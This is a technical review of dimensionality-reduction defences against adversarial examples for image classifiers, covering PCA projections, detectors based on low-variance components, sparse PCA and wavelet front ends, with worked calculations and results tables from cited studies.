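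At s = 0.1, the penalty on off-subspace weight is 100 times as large as before. As s approaches zero, B approaches the projection and the penalty forces the SVM's off-subspace weight to zero. Tanay and Griffin did the reverse when they rescaled all principal components to equal variance, which reduced the penalty on weight along the low-variance directions.

If the training data lie exactly in the subspace, retraining changes nothing, because Px = x for every training input. Retraining helps when the data lie only near the subspace, because it stops the classifier from using small variations that the projection will later remove.

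The third option is to feed the k coordinates Uᵀx to a smaller network. Since ‖Uᵀδ‖ = ‖Pδ‖, the ℓ2 geometry is the same, and a fully connected network can compute the same functions from Uᵀx as from Px. Training may still differ, because with the usual starting variance of one over the number of inputs, reducing 784 inputs to 32 makes each starting weight about five times as large. The k coordinates also don't form an image, so a convolutional network can't use them, whereas Px is still an image and works with any network. In all three cases one should measure the attack on the original pixels, because the attacker changes those.

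### Choosing the number of dimensions

For a fixed classifier and an input that lies in the smallest subspace considered, a larger k can only help the attacker, because every perturbation available at k is still available at k + 1, along with new ones. For real images, a larger k also restores information needed for classification.

Suppose a positive image has coordinates 3, 2 and 0.1 along the first three principal components, and the classifier gives them weights 1, 1 and 2. Its ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 3 for k = 1, 5/√2 or 3.54 for k = 2, and 5.2/√6 or 2.12 for k = 3. The distance grows with the second component because that component adds 2 to the output with a weight of only 1. It shrinks with the third, which adds only 0.2 to the output but has a weight of 2, so an attacker can change the output more by perturbing the image along it.

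Another positive image has coordinates −1, 3 and 0.1. With k = 1 the classifier outputs −1, so it gets the image wrong even without an attack. Retraining may improve the weights, but it can't recover the coordinates the projection discarded.

Bhagoji and colleagues consider this choice an advantage because it lets a system designer adjust the balance between accuracy and security. The variance explained is a poor guide to that balance, especially for photographs, so the designer has to measure accuracy and white-box robustness at each k.

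### Whether input dimension itself causes fragility

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) argues that a large number of input dimensions makes standard networks fragile, and that this is due to the networks rather than the images. If so, reducing the number of dimensions should help whatever the data look like.

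Their reasoning starts from a single neuron connected to all d inputs. Its weights start with variance 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift the output by ε‖w‖₁, which is roughly

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore doubles the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of their architecture. Their proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

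Under the ℓ2 measure, the growth with d comes from the choice of budget. The Euclidean length of the output's gradient doesn't depend on d in the theorem. The factor √d appears because the ℓ2 budget grows like √d, in proportion to the length of the image, and it disappears if the budget is fixed.

To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained very similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries grew like √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same strength.

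Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of length ε with a given probability if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable to perturbations of length bε with the same probability. Enlarging an image also multiplies its ℓ2 length by b, so the problem becomes neither harder nor easier.

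To see why, suppose a classifier of the small digits withstands every perturbation shorter than ε. We can classify an enlarged digit by averaging each b × b block and giving the averages to that classifier. A perturbation of length r changes the vector of averages by at most r/b, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least bε. Averaging each block is a projection onto the subspace of images with constant blocks. Enlarged digits already lie in that subspace, so the defence loses no information about them.

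Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. Shafahi and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, classifiers of enlarged digits were far easier to fool than classifiers of the original digits, even in absolute ℓ2 length. They attributed this to weak training. With adversarial training, the length of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the image width doubled, as their theorem predicts. The two papers' results are therefore consistent. A larger input makes an ordinarily trained network more fragile, but a robust classifier of the same images still exists.

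Copying pixels also adds many directions along which the data don't vary. At 256 pixels per edge, 63 of every 64 dimensions in the enlarged CIFAR-10 space lie outside the data's subspace. For a fully connected network, random starting weights that training leaves in place along those directions could explain the extra fragility. The perturbations needed to fool Tanay and Griffin's linear SVM, which has no random starting weights, grew in proportion to the enlarged images.

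Real high-resolution images contain detail that images enlarged by copying pixels don't. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per edge and at reduced sizes. Adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on the reduced ones. Shrinking a photograph by averaging is also a projection, and in this experiment it discarded directions that were useful even to a network trained for robustness.

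*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro et al., 2023) shows that extra input features can make even a linear model more or less robust. It studies the smallest-norm regression weights that fit every training point exactly. In its example, adding features made the model more robust when the norm used to select the weights matched the attack measure. When the weights have the smallest Euclidean length but the attack uses ℓ∞, the paper's bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features.

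### Input dimension or the gap between dimensions

Low-dimensional data should in principle make robustness easier. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if a class is spread evenly over the cube of possible images, and the classifier assigns that class at most half of the cube, then at least 99.97% of its images are mislabelled or lie within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of an adversarial example. This is true in any number of dimensions. But this guarantee of vulnerability weakens when the images are concentrated in a smaller part of the cube, and it is very weak for highly concentrated data.

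Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 input dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10's photographs, whose pixels are less strongly correlated.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the gap ℓ = d − k between the input dimension and the data dimension. The comparison above fits this explanation poorly if CIFAR-10 has the higher data dimension, since its gap would then be smaller. Their estimates disagree about which dataset has the higher data dimension. A method based on distances to the two nearest neighbours gives about 15 for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10, while local PCA gives 38 for MNIST and 9 for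 CIFAR-10.

Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained until the weights converge in direction. By then, what remains of the initial weights no longer matters, so the explanation of Melamed and colleagues doesn't apply. The data form several clusters, each a k-dimensional cloud with its own random offset in the full input space. The network learns to use these offsets to tell the clusters apart, so an attacker can change the predicted label by moving an input along a combination of the offsets.

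If the offsets' total length stays roughly constant, the bound on this attack's ℓ2 length is proportional to √(d/ℓ). For data of dimension 100, raising the input dimension from 200 to 2,000 lowers the bound by 27%, and raising it further hardly changes the bound. The ℓ∞ bound does fall towards zero, but largely because a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length has smaller coordinates when it is spread over more of them.

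Haldar and colleagues also find that, when the gap is large, the bound on the ℓ2 attack within the data's own directions is comparable to the bound on the off-subspace attack. If the true lengths of the two attacks were equal and the network were roughly linear, removing the off-subspace directions would lengthen the shortest ℓ2 attack by a factor of only √2.

A projection might not even remove those directions. The offsets differ between clusters, so the dataset as a whole varies along those directions, and PCA would keep them if the offsets were long enough. In one of the simulations, the offsets were about as long as the cluster means.

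The experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of the gap from that of the input dimension. Haldar and colleagues rescaled photographs of dogs and churches to 64, 128 and 320 pixels per edge. The estimated data dimension stayed near 30, and networks were easier to fool on larger images with the same ℓ∞ budget. But the input dimension and the gap rose together, so the √d growth described by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues would explain the result equally well. Haldar and colleagues also added a grey border to MNIST digits, which made the networks easier to fool under both measures. A border three pixels wide adds 372 inputs with the constant value 0.5. That widens the gap, but it also increases the offset distance, which can affect vulnerability on its own.

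In one simulation that kept the input dimension at 2,000 and raised the data dimension, the networks became more robust, as the gap account predicts. However, the cluster means also moved farther apart as the data dimension rose, which would by itself make the classes easier to separate robustly.

Smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly in the simulations. This is evidence that leftover starting weights aren't the only source of off-subspace attacks, although one would expect another source in data with offsets of this kind.

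### How many directions an attacker can use

A projection helps only if an attacker needs much longer perturbations in the directions it leaves open. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the perturbations needed lengthen as the directions of the shortest ones are excluded. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 directions and found all 50 for every image.

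The table gives the accuracy of two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture when the attacker uses only the first, fifth or tenth direction.

| Training | ℓ2 length | 1st direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
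| Adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

Blocking the nine best directions would barely protect the ordinary network, since a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth still fools it on nearly nine images in ten. The distance to the boundary grew more and more slowly with further directions. In the ordinary network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction. The search can miss shorter perturbations, so the true distances may be smaller.

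A linear classifier with ten classes could not behave like this. Its label depends on nine differences between outputs, so an attacker would have no directions left after nine perpendicular ones. The gain formula ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ therefore describes a real network only near a given image, where the network is roughly linear. Farther away, the boundary bends and the attacker can reach other classes.

The 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 available, and Paiton and colleagues did not measure how much of each lies within the leading principal components. Their result rules out a defence that blocks a few bad directions, but not a projection that removes almost all of the 3,072, as keeping 216 components would.

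Even a successful projection of that kind would only multiply a very small distance. If it achieved the gain of 3.8 estimated above for evenly spread weights, an attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.95 instead of 0.25 to reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to about 2%. The adversarially trained network still gets 36% right at a length of 1.

On MNIST, by contrast, Paiton and colleagues found fewer than 30 adversarial directions for more than 95% of the 500 digits they tested. In an ordinarily trained network, a perturbation of length 2 along the first direction reduced accuracy to 1.8%, but one along the fifth reduced it only to 83.5%. They think the search was harder partly because most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so many perturbations would push them outside the allowed range. An attacker who loses the best few directions on MNIST has only much less effective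 ones left, so a projection has a better chance of working on digits than on photographs.

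## Projecting onto principal components: the experiments

Bhagoji and colleagues tested PCA projections on MNIST digits and smartphone motion-sensor readings. On both, the projections made classifiers harder to attack, even when the attacker knew about the defence. But Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test on digits and found that an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the defended networks.

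### Retraining on the leading components

Bhagoji and colleagues kept the k components with the most variance and retrained each classifier on those k coordinates. They expected this to help because a low-variance component needs a large weight to affect a linear classifier's output. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some component, the classifier needs a weight of 100 for that component to change the output by about 1. An attacker can then change the output by 1 with a perturbation of 0.01. They plotted the weights of a linear SVM trained on MNIST, and many of the low-variance components did have large weights. The main exception to this pattern was the first component, which has the most variance but also had the largest weight, because it lies close to the line between the class means.

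For a linear SVM, a formula gives the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to the whole classifier, including the projection, so no white-box attack on the SVM could succeed with a smaller ℓ2 perturbation. They also trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and tested three attacks on it. Two take a single step along the gradient, one with a limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm and the other with a limit on its ℓ∞ norm. The third, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation. The white-box versions of all three computed their gradients through the projection.

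The table shows how many times larger the perturbation had to be with the defence than without it to fool the classifier on 60% of the test inputs.

| Data and classifier | Attack | Attacker knows of projection | Components kept | Increase in perturbation | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear SVM | Shortest ℓ2 | No | 80 | 25× | 91.5% → 90.6% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | Shortest ℓ2 | Yes | 80 | 6× | 91.5% → 90.6% |
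| MNIST, network | One step, ℓ2 | Yes | 40 | 1.5× | 97.5% → 96.7% |
| MNIST, network | One step, ℓ∞ | Yes | 40 | 2.2× | 97.5% → 96.7% |
| MNIST, network | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | Yes | 40 | 1.7× | 97.5% → 96.7% |
| Phone sensors, linear SVM | Shortest ℓ2 | Yes | 70 | 1.5× | 96.7% → 94.4% |

(Bhagoji and colleagues' own summary puts the SVM's loss of accuracy on MNIST at 0.22 percentage points. That is the network's loss with 80 components. Their detailed figures show the SVM losing 0.88 points.)

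The defence looks much stronger when the attacker doesn't know about it. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack fooled the undefended SVM on 99% of digits. With projection onto 80 principal components, an attacker unaware of the projection fooled the SVM on 2% of digits, and an attacker who knew about it fooled the SVM on about 20%.

Some later studies report only the first kind of result. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018) compressed MNIST digits to 40 numbers with an autoencoder instead of PCA. Under a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, accuracy rose from 2.55% to 46.29%. They left out white-box attacks because they thought an attacker was very unlikely to know so much about the system.

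If a classifier's weights were spread evenly over all 784 directions, keeping 80 components would increase the ℓ2 distance to the boundary by a factor of about 3.1, and keeping 40 by about 4.4. The SVM gained more than this, as one would expect if its weights were concentrated on the low-variance components. The perturbation needed to fool it on half the digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95, a factor of 5.9. The network gained only a factor of 1.7, much less than 4.4. If we treat the network as roughly linear and ignore the effect of retraining, this means that the 40 leading components already held about 35% of the squared length of its gradient, although they make up only 5% of the directions.

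Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a gentler version, which they call anti-whitening. It keeps every component but multiplies each by a power of its standard deviation, so a classifier needs even larger weights to use the low-variance ones. Squaring the standard deviation worked about as well as keeping 40 components with PCA. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the one-step attack succeeded on 34% of digits with anti-whitening, 39% with PCA and 72% with neither. Anti-whitening lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points, compared with 0.76 for PCA. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on removing any direction completely.

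### Carlini and Wagner's test

Carlini and Wagner trained 26 fully connected networks of the same design on MNIST, keeping between 9 and 784 principal components. The networks with more than 25 components all reached at least 97% accuracy, and those with fewer than 25 were less accurate.

They then ran targeted white-box attacks on all 26 networks. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class in advance and looks for the shortest perturbation that produces it, which is usually longer than the shortest one that causes any misclassification. They measured robustness by the mean ℓ2 length of these perturbations. The network with 25 components was the hardest to attack, requiring perturbations nearly three times as long as those for the network that kept all 784.

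This is a larger gain than the 1.7 that Bhagoji and colleagues measured with the same type of attack, but they kept 40 components and counted any wrong class as a success for the attacker. PCA helped this kind of network in both comparisons.

Carlini and Wagner then compared the 25-component network with ordinary convolutional networks. Almost any convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool and more accurate, at 99.5%. Switching to a convolutional network is therefore a better way to read digits reliably than adding PCA.

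To test whether PCA would also help a convolutional network, Carlini and Wagner trained one on projected digits, which they kept as 784-pixel images. It reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components, but it was no harder to fool than one trained on the original digits. Bhagoji and colleagues had already found that PCA helped a convolutional network only marginally. They suggested that PCA removes local detail that the convolutional layers rely on.

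Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence "is not secure against white-box attacks". Bhagoji and colleagues had claimed only that it would make the attacker use longer perturbations, which it does on fully connected networks. The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the defence with. On images, the fair comparison is a good convolutional network, which does better than PCA. The phone-sensor data consist of 561 summary features, not a grid of pixels, so a convolutional network isn't an obvious alternative, and a gain of 1.5 may be worth losing 2.3 points of accuracy.

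### Why the fully connected network gained and the convolutional one did not

The contrast fits the theory that fragility comes from starting weights that training never changes. A projection can remove the effect of these weights from a fully connected network, but a convolutional network probably has no such weights. Neither Bhagoji and colleagues nor Carlini and Wagner varied the starting weights, so this explanation is a conjecture.

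Two of their findings suggest it can't be the whole explanation. First, very few directions in MNIST are truly unused. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 principal components together hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. If a network's gradient were spread evenly over all 784 directions, removing those 74 would lengthen the shortest perturbation by only 5%. Most of the nearly threefold gain must come from directions in which the digits vary a little.

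The SVM also gained more than the network, although a linear SVM has no random starting weights to preserve. Its large weights on low-variance components came from training, as in Tanay and Griffin's overfitted SVMs. Training may also have produced some of the fully connected network's large weights on those components.

One could separate the two causes by training fully connected networks from much smaller starting weights and measuring the gain from PCA again. If the gain mostly disappeared, leftover starting weights were the main cause. If it stayed the same, training must have put the weight on the directions that PCA removes. Weight decay would be a less useful test because it shrinks both the leftover weights and the learned ones.

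The convolutional result is also ambiguous. Projecting a fixed classifier's inputs can't shorten the shortest ℓ2 attack on an image that already lies in the subspace. If projection didn't lengthen the attack either, the original network's shortest attacks already lay almost entirely within the leading components. But Carlini and Wagner retrained their network on projected digits, and the new network may have been more fragile within the subspace, which would cancel any gain from projection. Projecting the original network's inputs without retraining it would show which explanation is right.

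### Detecting attacks in the low-variance components

If adversarial perturbations rely on low-variance directions, a defender could use those directions to detect an attack instead of removing them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) built such a detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They computed an image's coordinates along the principal components and divided each by the standard deviation of the training images along that component. For an ordinary image, the rescaled coordinates should all be of similar size. The detector flagged images with unusually high variance among the last few hundred or few thousand rescaled coordinates (the last 85 for MNIST).

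The detector's score is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher variance than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet against a one-step attack. Against an attack that took many small steps, it scored 100% on MNIST and about 92% to 93% on the other two.

The MNIST result was suspiciously good. Under the one-step attack, every adversarial digit had a variance more than ten billion standard deviations above the mean for clean digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels around the edge of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of these pixels. Clean digits barely vary along those components, so the detector divides by a number close to zero, and even a faint grey mark near the edge produces a very large coordinate. Typical attacks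 leave such marks because nothing restricts them from changing edge pixels.

The detector was therefore responding mainly to an artifact of how MNIST was made, and an attacker could evade detection by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

That conflicts with the 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported on CIFAR-10. The most likely reason is that the attacks differed, though neither paper tested this explanation. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept an adversarial image only if the network gave the wrong class a probability above 50%, and their one-step attack changed pixels by up to 10/255. Carlini and Wagner used the nearest adversarial example they could find, which leaves a much weaker signal to detect.

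Hendrycks and Gimpel tried to evade their own detector by adding a term to the attack that kept the variance within one standard deviation of its usual value. Their search found no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector more simply, by changing images only along the first k components. This leaves the later coordinates the same as in the clean image, so the detector has nothing to detect. The first search failed because the optimisation was difficult, so its failure was not evidence that no such examples existed.

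Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, applied PCA to one image at a time. They treated the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as data points and computed their principal components. Then they rebuilt the photograph from fewer and fewer components until the network's label changed, and recorded the number of components remaining and the network's confidence at that point. A simple classifier used these two numbers to classify the photograph as adversarial or not.

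Jere and colleagues tested three attacks on three networks, with 100 adversarial images for each combination. A detector trained and tested on the same combination was right 94.81% of the time. When they tested it on other attacks and networks, its accuracy averaged 93.36%. The attackers knew everything about the networks, but Jere and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to evade the detector.

In *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment with a wider range of attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 network and the simpler of their two detectors. Guessing would score about 50%.

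| Attack | Setting | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | n/a | 99.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 79.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 58.5% |
| One step | 0.03 | 69.5% |
| One step | 0.1 | 64.0% |
| One step | 0.5 | 81.0% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as it has crossed the decision boundary, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one. A small change to the image, such as removing a few components, can then restore the correct label. Gupte and colleagues found that removing components did so for every image they tested on ResNet-18, and for 83.4% of images on VGG-11, another convolutional network. But taking the network's second-ranked class, with no PCA, also recovered the correct label for 96.4% of images on ResNet-18 and 71.6% on VGG-11. The detector therefore mostly picks up images very close to the boundary,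 and its success doesn't show that their perturbations lie off any data subspace. An attacker could probably defeat it by pushing the image somewhat farther past the boundary. Gupte and colleagues also suspected that an attacker who knew of the method could bypass it.

### Sparse components

A principal component usually gives weight to nearly every pixel, which makes it vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks because they can change every pixel at once. Sparse PCA looks for high-variance directions that use only a few pixels each. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares PCA and sparse PCA as front ends for classifiers.

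Steunou and colleagues' theory covers a linear classifier that receives the reduced coordinates Wx, where each row of W is one component. If its weights on these coordinates are u, its weights on the original pixels are Wᵀu. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the classifier's output divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks, or by ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. They argue that sparsity reduces both norms and so increases both distances.

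The argument is sound for ℓ∞. If a component of length 1 spreads its weight evenly over all 784 pixels of a digit, its absolute weights add up to 28, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can shift the coordinate along that component by 2.8. Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or about 39 pixels. If the weight is spread evenly over those, the sum is 6.2 and the attacker can shift the coordinate by only 0.62.

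The argument doesn't work for ℓ2. Ordinary principal components are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖Wᵀu‖₂ always equals ‖u‖₂. Sparse components, as the paper defines them, also have length 1 but need not be perpendicular. If they aren't, ‖Wᵀu‖₂ is smaller than ‖u‖₂ for some u and larger for others, but the average of its square over all directions of u is unchanged. Sparsity alone therefore gives no general ℓ2 advantage, though the choice of pixels may still affect how well the classes separate.

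A small network with two hidden layers received between 100 and 200 components, from either MNIST or greyscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. The white-box attacks were adapted to the front end by computing gradients through it. On MNIST, under a one-step ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was even wider under multi-step attacks. Sparse PCA also did better on the airplanes and frogs, and slightly better under an attack that uses only the network's outputs.

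Under ℓ2 attacks, the two front ends performed about equally on MNIST for small perturbations, as the corrected argument suggests. Sparse PCA had a clearer lead on the airplanes and frogs, and the norms do not explain that lead. The ℓ2 attacks on MNIST were also very weak, with perturbations of at most 0.2, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues needed about 1.3 to fool an undefended network on 60% of digits with a single gradient step.

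Steunou and colleagues compared sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA. They didn't test a convolutional network or a network without a front end, so their results don't answer Carlini and Wagner's objection. Sparse PCA could improve on ordinary PCA and still leave the classifier easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network.

*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) shows that, for a single component, finding the direction that best reconstructs the data under worst-case ℓ∞ changes to the inputs amounts to ordinary PCA with a penalty that favours sparse weights. This supports using sparse PCA against ℓ∞ attacks, but the result only concerns reconstruction, and a classifier can still be fragile when the reconstruction is good.

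### PCA with adversarial training

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested combining PCA with adversarial training, hoping the two would protect a network better than either alone. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, tried this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They built the projection into the first layer of a fully connected network, so their 40-step PGD attack took it into account. They also widened the other layers to make up for the smaller input.

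PCA significantly reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks, both with and without an attack, and did so more than in networks with ordinary training. Rao and colleagues concluded that PCA conflicts with the aim of adversarial training. One possible reason is that adversarial training already makes a network rely less on fragile low-variance directions. Projection would then add little protection and would mainly remove information that the network could have used safely.

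Rao and colleagues also measured how closely the directions used inside each network matched the leading principal components. The match was closer in ordinary networks than in adversarially trained ones. One would expect the opposite if ordinary networks were fragile because they relied on low-variance directions. However, the measure was a plain product of weights and components, which also grows with the size of the weights, so the comparison doesn't settle whether that explanation is right.

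PCA and adversarial training did work well together on a different task. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) studied systems that learn a single class and flag anything that doesn't belong to it. They applied PCA to the compressed representation inside an autoencoder instead of to the image, and reported better robustness against eight attacks. They point out that such a system can discard a lot of information because it has to represent only one class. A classifier has to keep the information that distinguishes its classes, so they expect such severe compression to reduce its accuracy.

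PCA front ends have also not yet been shown to work on the standard robustness test for photographs, which uses all ten CIFAR-10 classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best network that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 kept more than 70% accuracy on that test. Bhagoji and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner, and Rao and colleagues tried input PCA on digits, clothes and sensor readings, and Steunou and colleagues went no further than distinguishing greyscale airplanes from frogs.

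## Keeping only the largest wavelet coefficients of each image

PCA projects every image onto the same subspace. Marzi and colleagues designed a front end that chooses a different subspace for each image, spanned by the few wavelets with the largest coefficients in that image. On handwritten digits, the front end preserved most of a linear classifier's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks that reduced accuracy to zero without it. Nar and colleagues wrote that their account of small margins confirms these results, but the experiment doesn't test that account.

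### How the front end works

A wavelet is a pattern of positive and negative values, usually confined to one patch of an image. A wavelet transform represents an image of N pixels as N coefficients, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present. The front end computes the coefficients, keeps the K with the largest absolute values, sets the others to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. The theory assumes that the patterns ψ₁, …, ψ_N are perpendicular unit vectors and that a clean image has at most K nonzero coefficients. Under these assumptions, the front end leaves clean images unchanged.

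Take an "image" of four pixels in a row and these four patterns:

ψ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, ψ₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, ψ₃ = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, ψ₄ = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2.

The image (5, 5, 1, 1) has coefficients 6, 4, 0 and 0, and the image (5, 1, 3, 3) has coefficients 6, 0, 2.83 and 0. With K = 2, the front end keeps ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the first image but ψ₁ and ψ₃ for the second. It therefore removes a small perturbation along ψ₃ from the first image but not from the second.

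### How much an attacker can change the output

Marzi and colleagues measured an attack's damage by how much it changes the output of a linear classifier with weights w. For each image x, the front end keeps K patterns, and Pₓ is the projection onto them. If the attack doesn't change which patterns are kept, a perturbation e reaches the classifier as Pₓe and changes the output by w·Pₓe = (Pₓw)·e.

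The best ℓ∞ attack again changes every pixel by the full budget ε. An attacker who doesn't know about the front end takes the signs of these changes from w, while one who knows about it takes them from Pₓw. The last two columns of the table show the damage for the two images above when w = (3, −1, 1, 1).

| Setting | Damage | Image (5, 5, 1, 1) | Image (5, 1, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No front end | ε‖w‖₁ | 6ε | 6ε |
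| Front end, semi-white-box attack | ε\|sign(w)·Pₓw\| | 2ε | 6ε |
| Front end, white-box attack | ε‖Pₓw‖₁ | 4ε | 6ε |

The second image gets no protection, because the classifier's weights happen to lie entirely within the subspace that the front end keeps for that image. With this kind of defence, robustness can differ from image to image even though the classifier is linear.

### When an attack changes the kept coefficients

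These formulas require the front end to keep the same K patterns before and after the attack. Marzi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the coefficient of ψ by at most ε‖ψ‖₁. Let M be the largest ‖ψ‖₁ of any pattern and λ the smallest nonzero coefficient of the clean image, in absolute value. A kept coefficient can fall by at most εM, and a discarded one can rise from zero to at most εM, so the kept set stays the same if

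λ/ε > 2M.

For the image (5, 5, 1, 1), λ = 4 and M = 2, so the condition holds for any ε below 1. This bound is conservative, since the kept set stays the same for ε up to about 1.66. The condition is easier to meet with wavelets confined to small patches, because a pattern spread evenly over m pixels has ‖ψ‖₁ = √m, which is 4 for 16 pixels and 28 for a whole MNIST image.

Real images have few coefficients that are exactly zero, so in practice the front end's stability depends on the gap between the smallest coefficient it keeps and the largest it discards. Suppose these two coefficients are 3.1 and 3.0. A perturbation of Euclidean length about 0.07 can lower the first and raise the second by just over 0.05 each, and the front end then keeps the second instead of the first. Its output loses a component of length 3.1 and gains one of length 3.05, so it changes by a length of 4.3. This front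 end can therefore make a perturbation about 60 times longer, whereas a fixed projection never lengthens one.

### The two attenuation theorems

Marzi and colleagues estimated the typical benefit by treating the classifier's weights as independent, identically distributed random variables with a mean and median of zero. If μ is the average absolute weight, the damage without a front end is about εμN.

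In a semi-white-box attack, each kept pattern ψₖ contributes ε(ψₖ·w)(ψₖ·sign(w)) to the damage. The products of one pixel's weight and another pixel's sign average to zero, which leaves only the products of each pixel's weight and its own sign, so the contribution averages εμ. The total over K patterns is therefore about εμK, and the paper's first theorem proves that the damage divided by K converges to εμ as K grows. The front end thus reduces the damage to about K/N of its original size. Keeping 16 of 784 coefficients would reduce it 49-fold.

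A white-box attack does more damage, because the attacker can fit the perturbation to the kept patterns. It is at most

ε Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁,

where the sum runs over the K kept patterns, and it reaches this value if the patterns don't overlap. The second theorem concludes that the damage is of order K·polylog(N), where polylog(N) stands for some fixed power of log N. Relative to no defence, that is an attenuation of order K·polylog(N)/N. The proof requires ‖ψₖ‖₁ to grow no faster than log N, which excludes patterns that cover a fixed share of the image.

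Such a growth rate is not very informative for an image of 784 pixels, because with K = 16, K·log(N)/N is 14%, but replacing log(N) with log²(N) gives 91%. The sum is more informative. If the weights are Gaussian and each kept pattern covers 16 pixels that no other kept pattern covers, a white-box attack does about 8% of the damage it would do without the defence. If every pattern spreads over the whole image, it does about 14%. Localised patterns therefore help against ℓ∞ attacks, but most of the reduction comes from keeping few patterns.

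Training fits a classifier's weights to the images, so the weights aren't random. If they lie mostly along the patterns that the front end keeps, the attenuation is weaker than the theorems predict. Retraining the classifier on the front end's output probably pushes the weights toward those patterns.

### Telling 3s from 7s

Marzi and colleagues trained a linear SVM to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. They then retrained it on images passed through the front end. Keeping 2% of the coefficients, or about 16 of 784, worked best for this pair, and the best share for other pairs was between 1% and 5%. The table gives test accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

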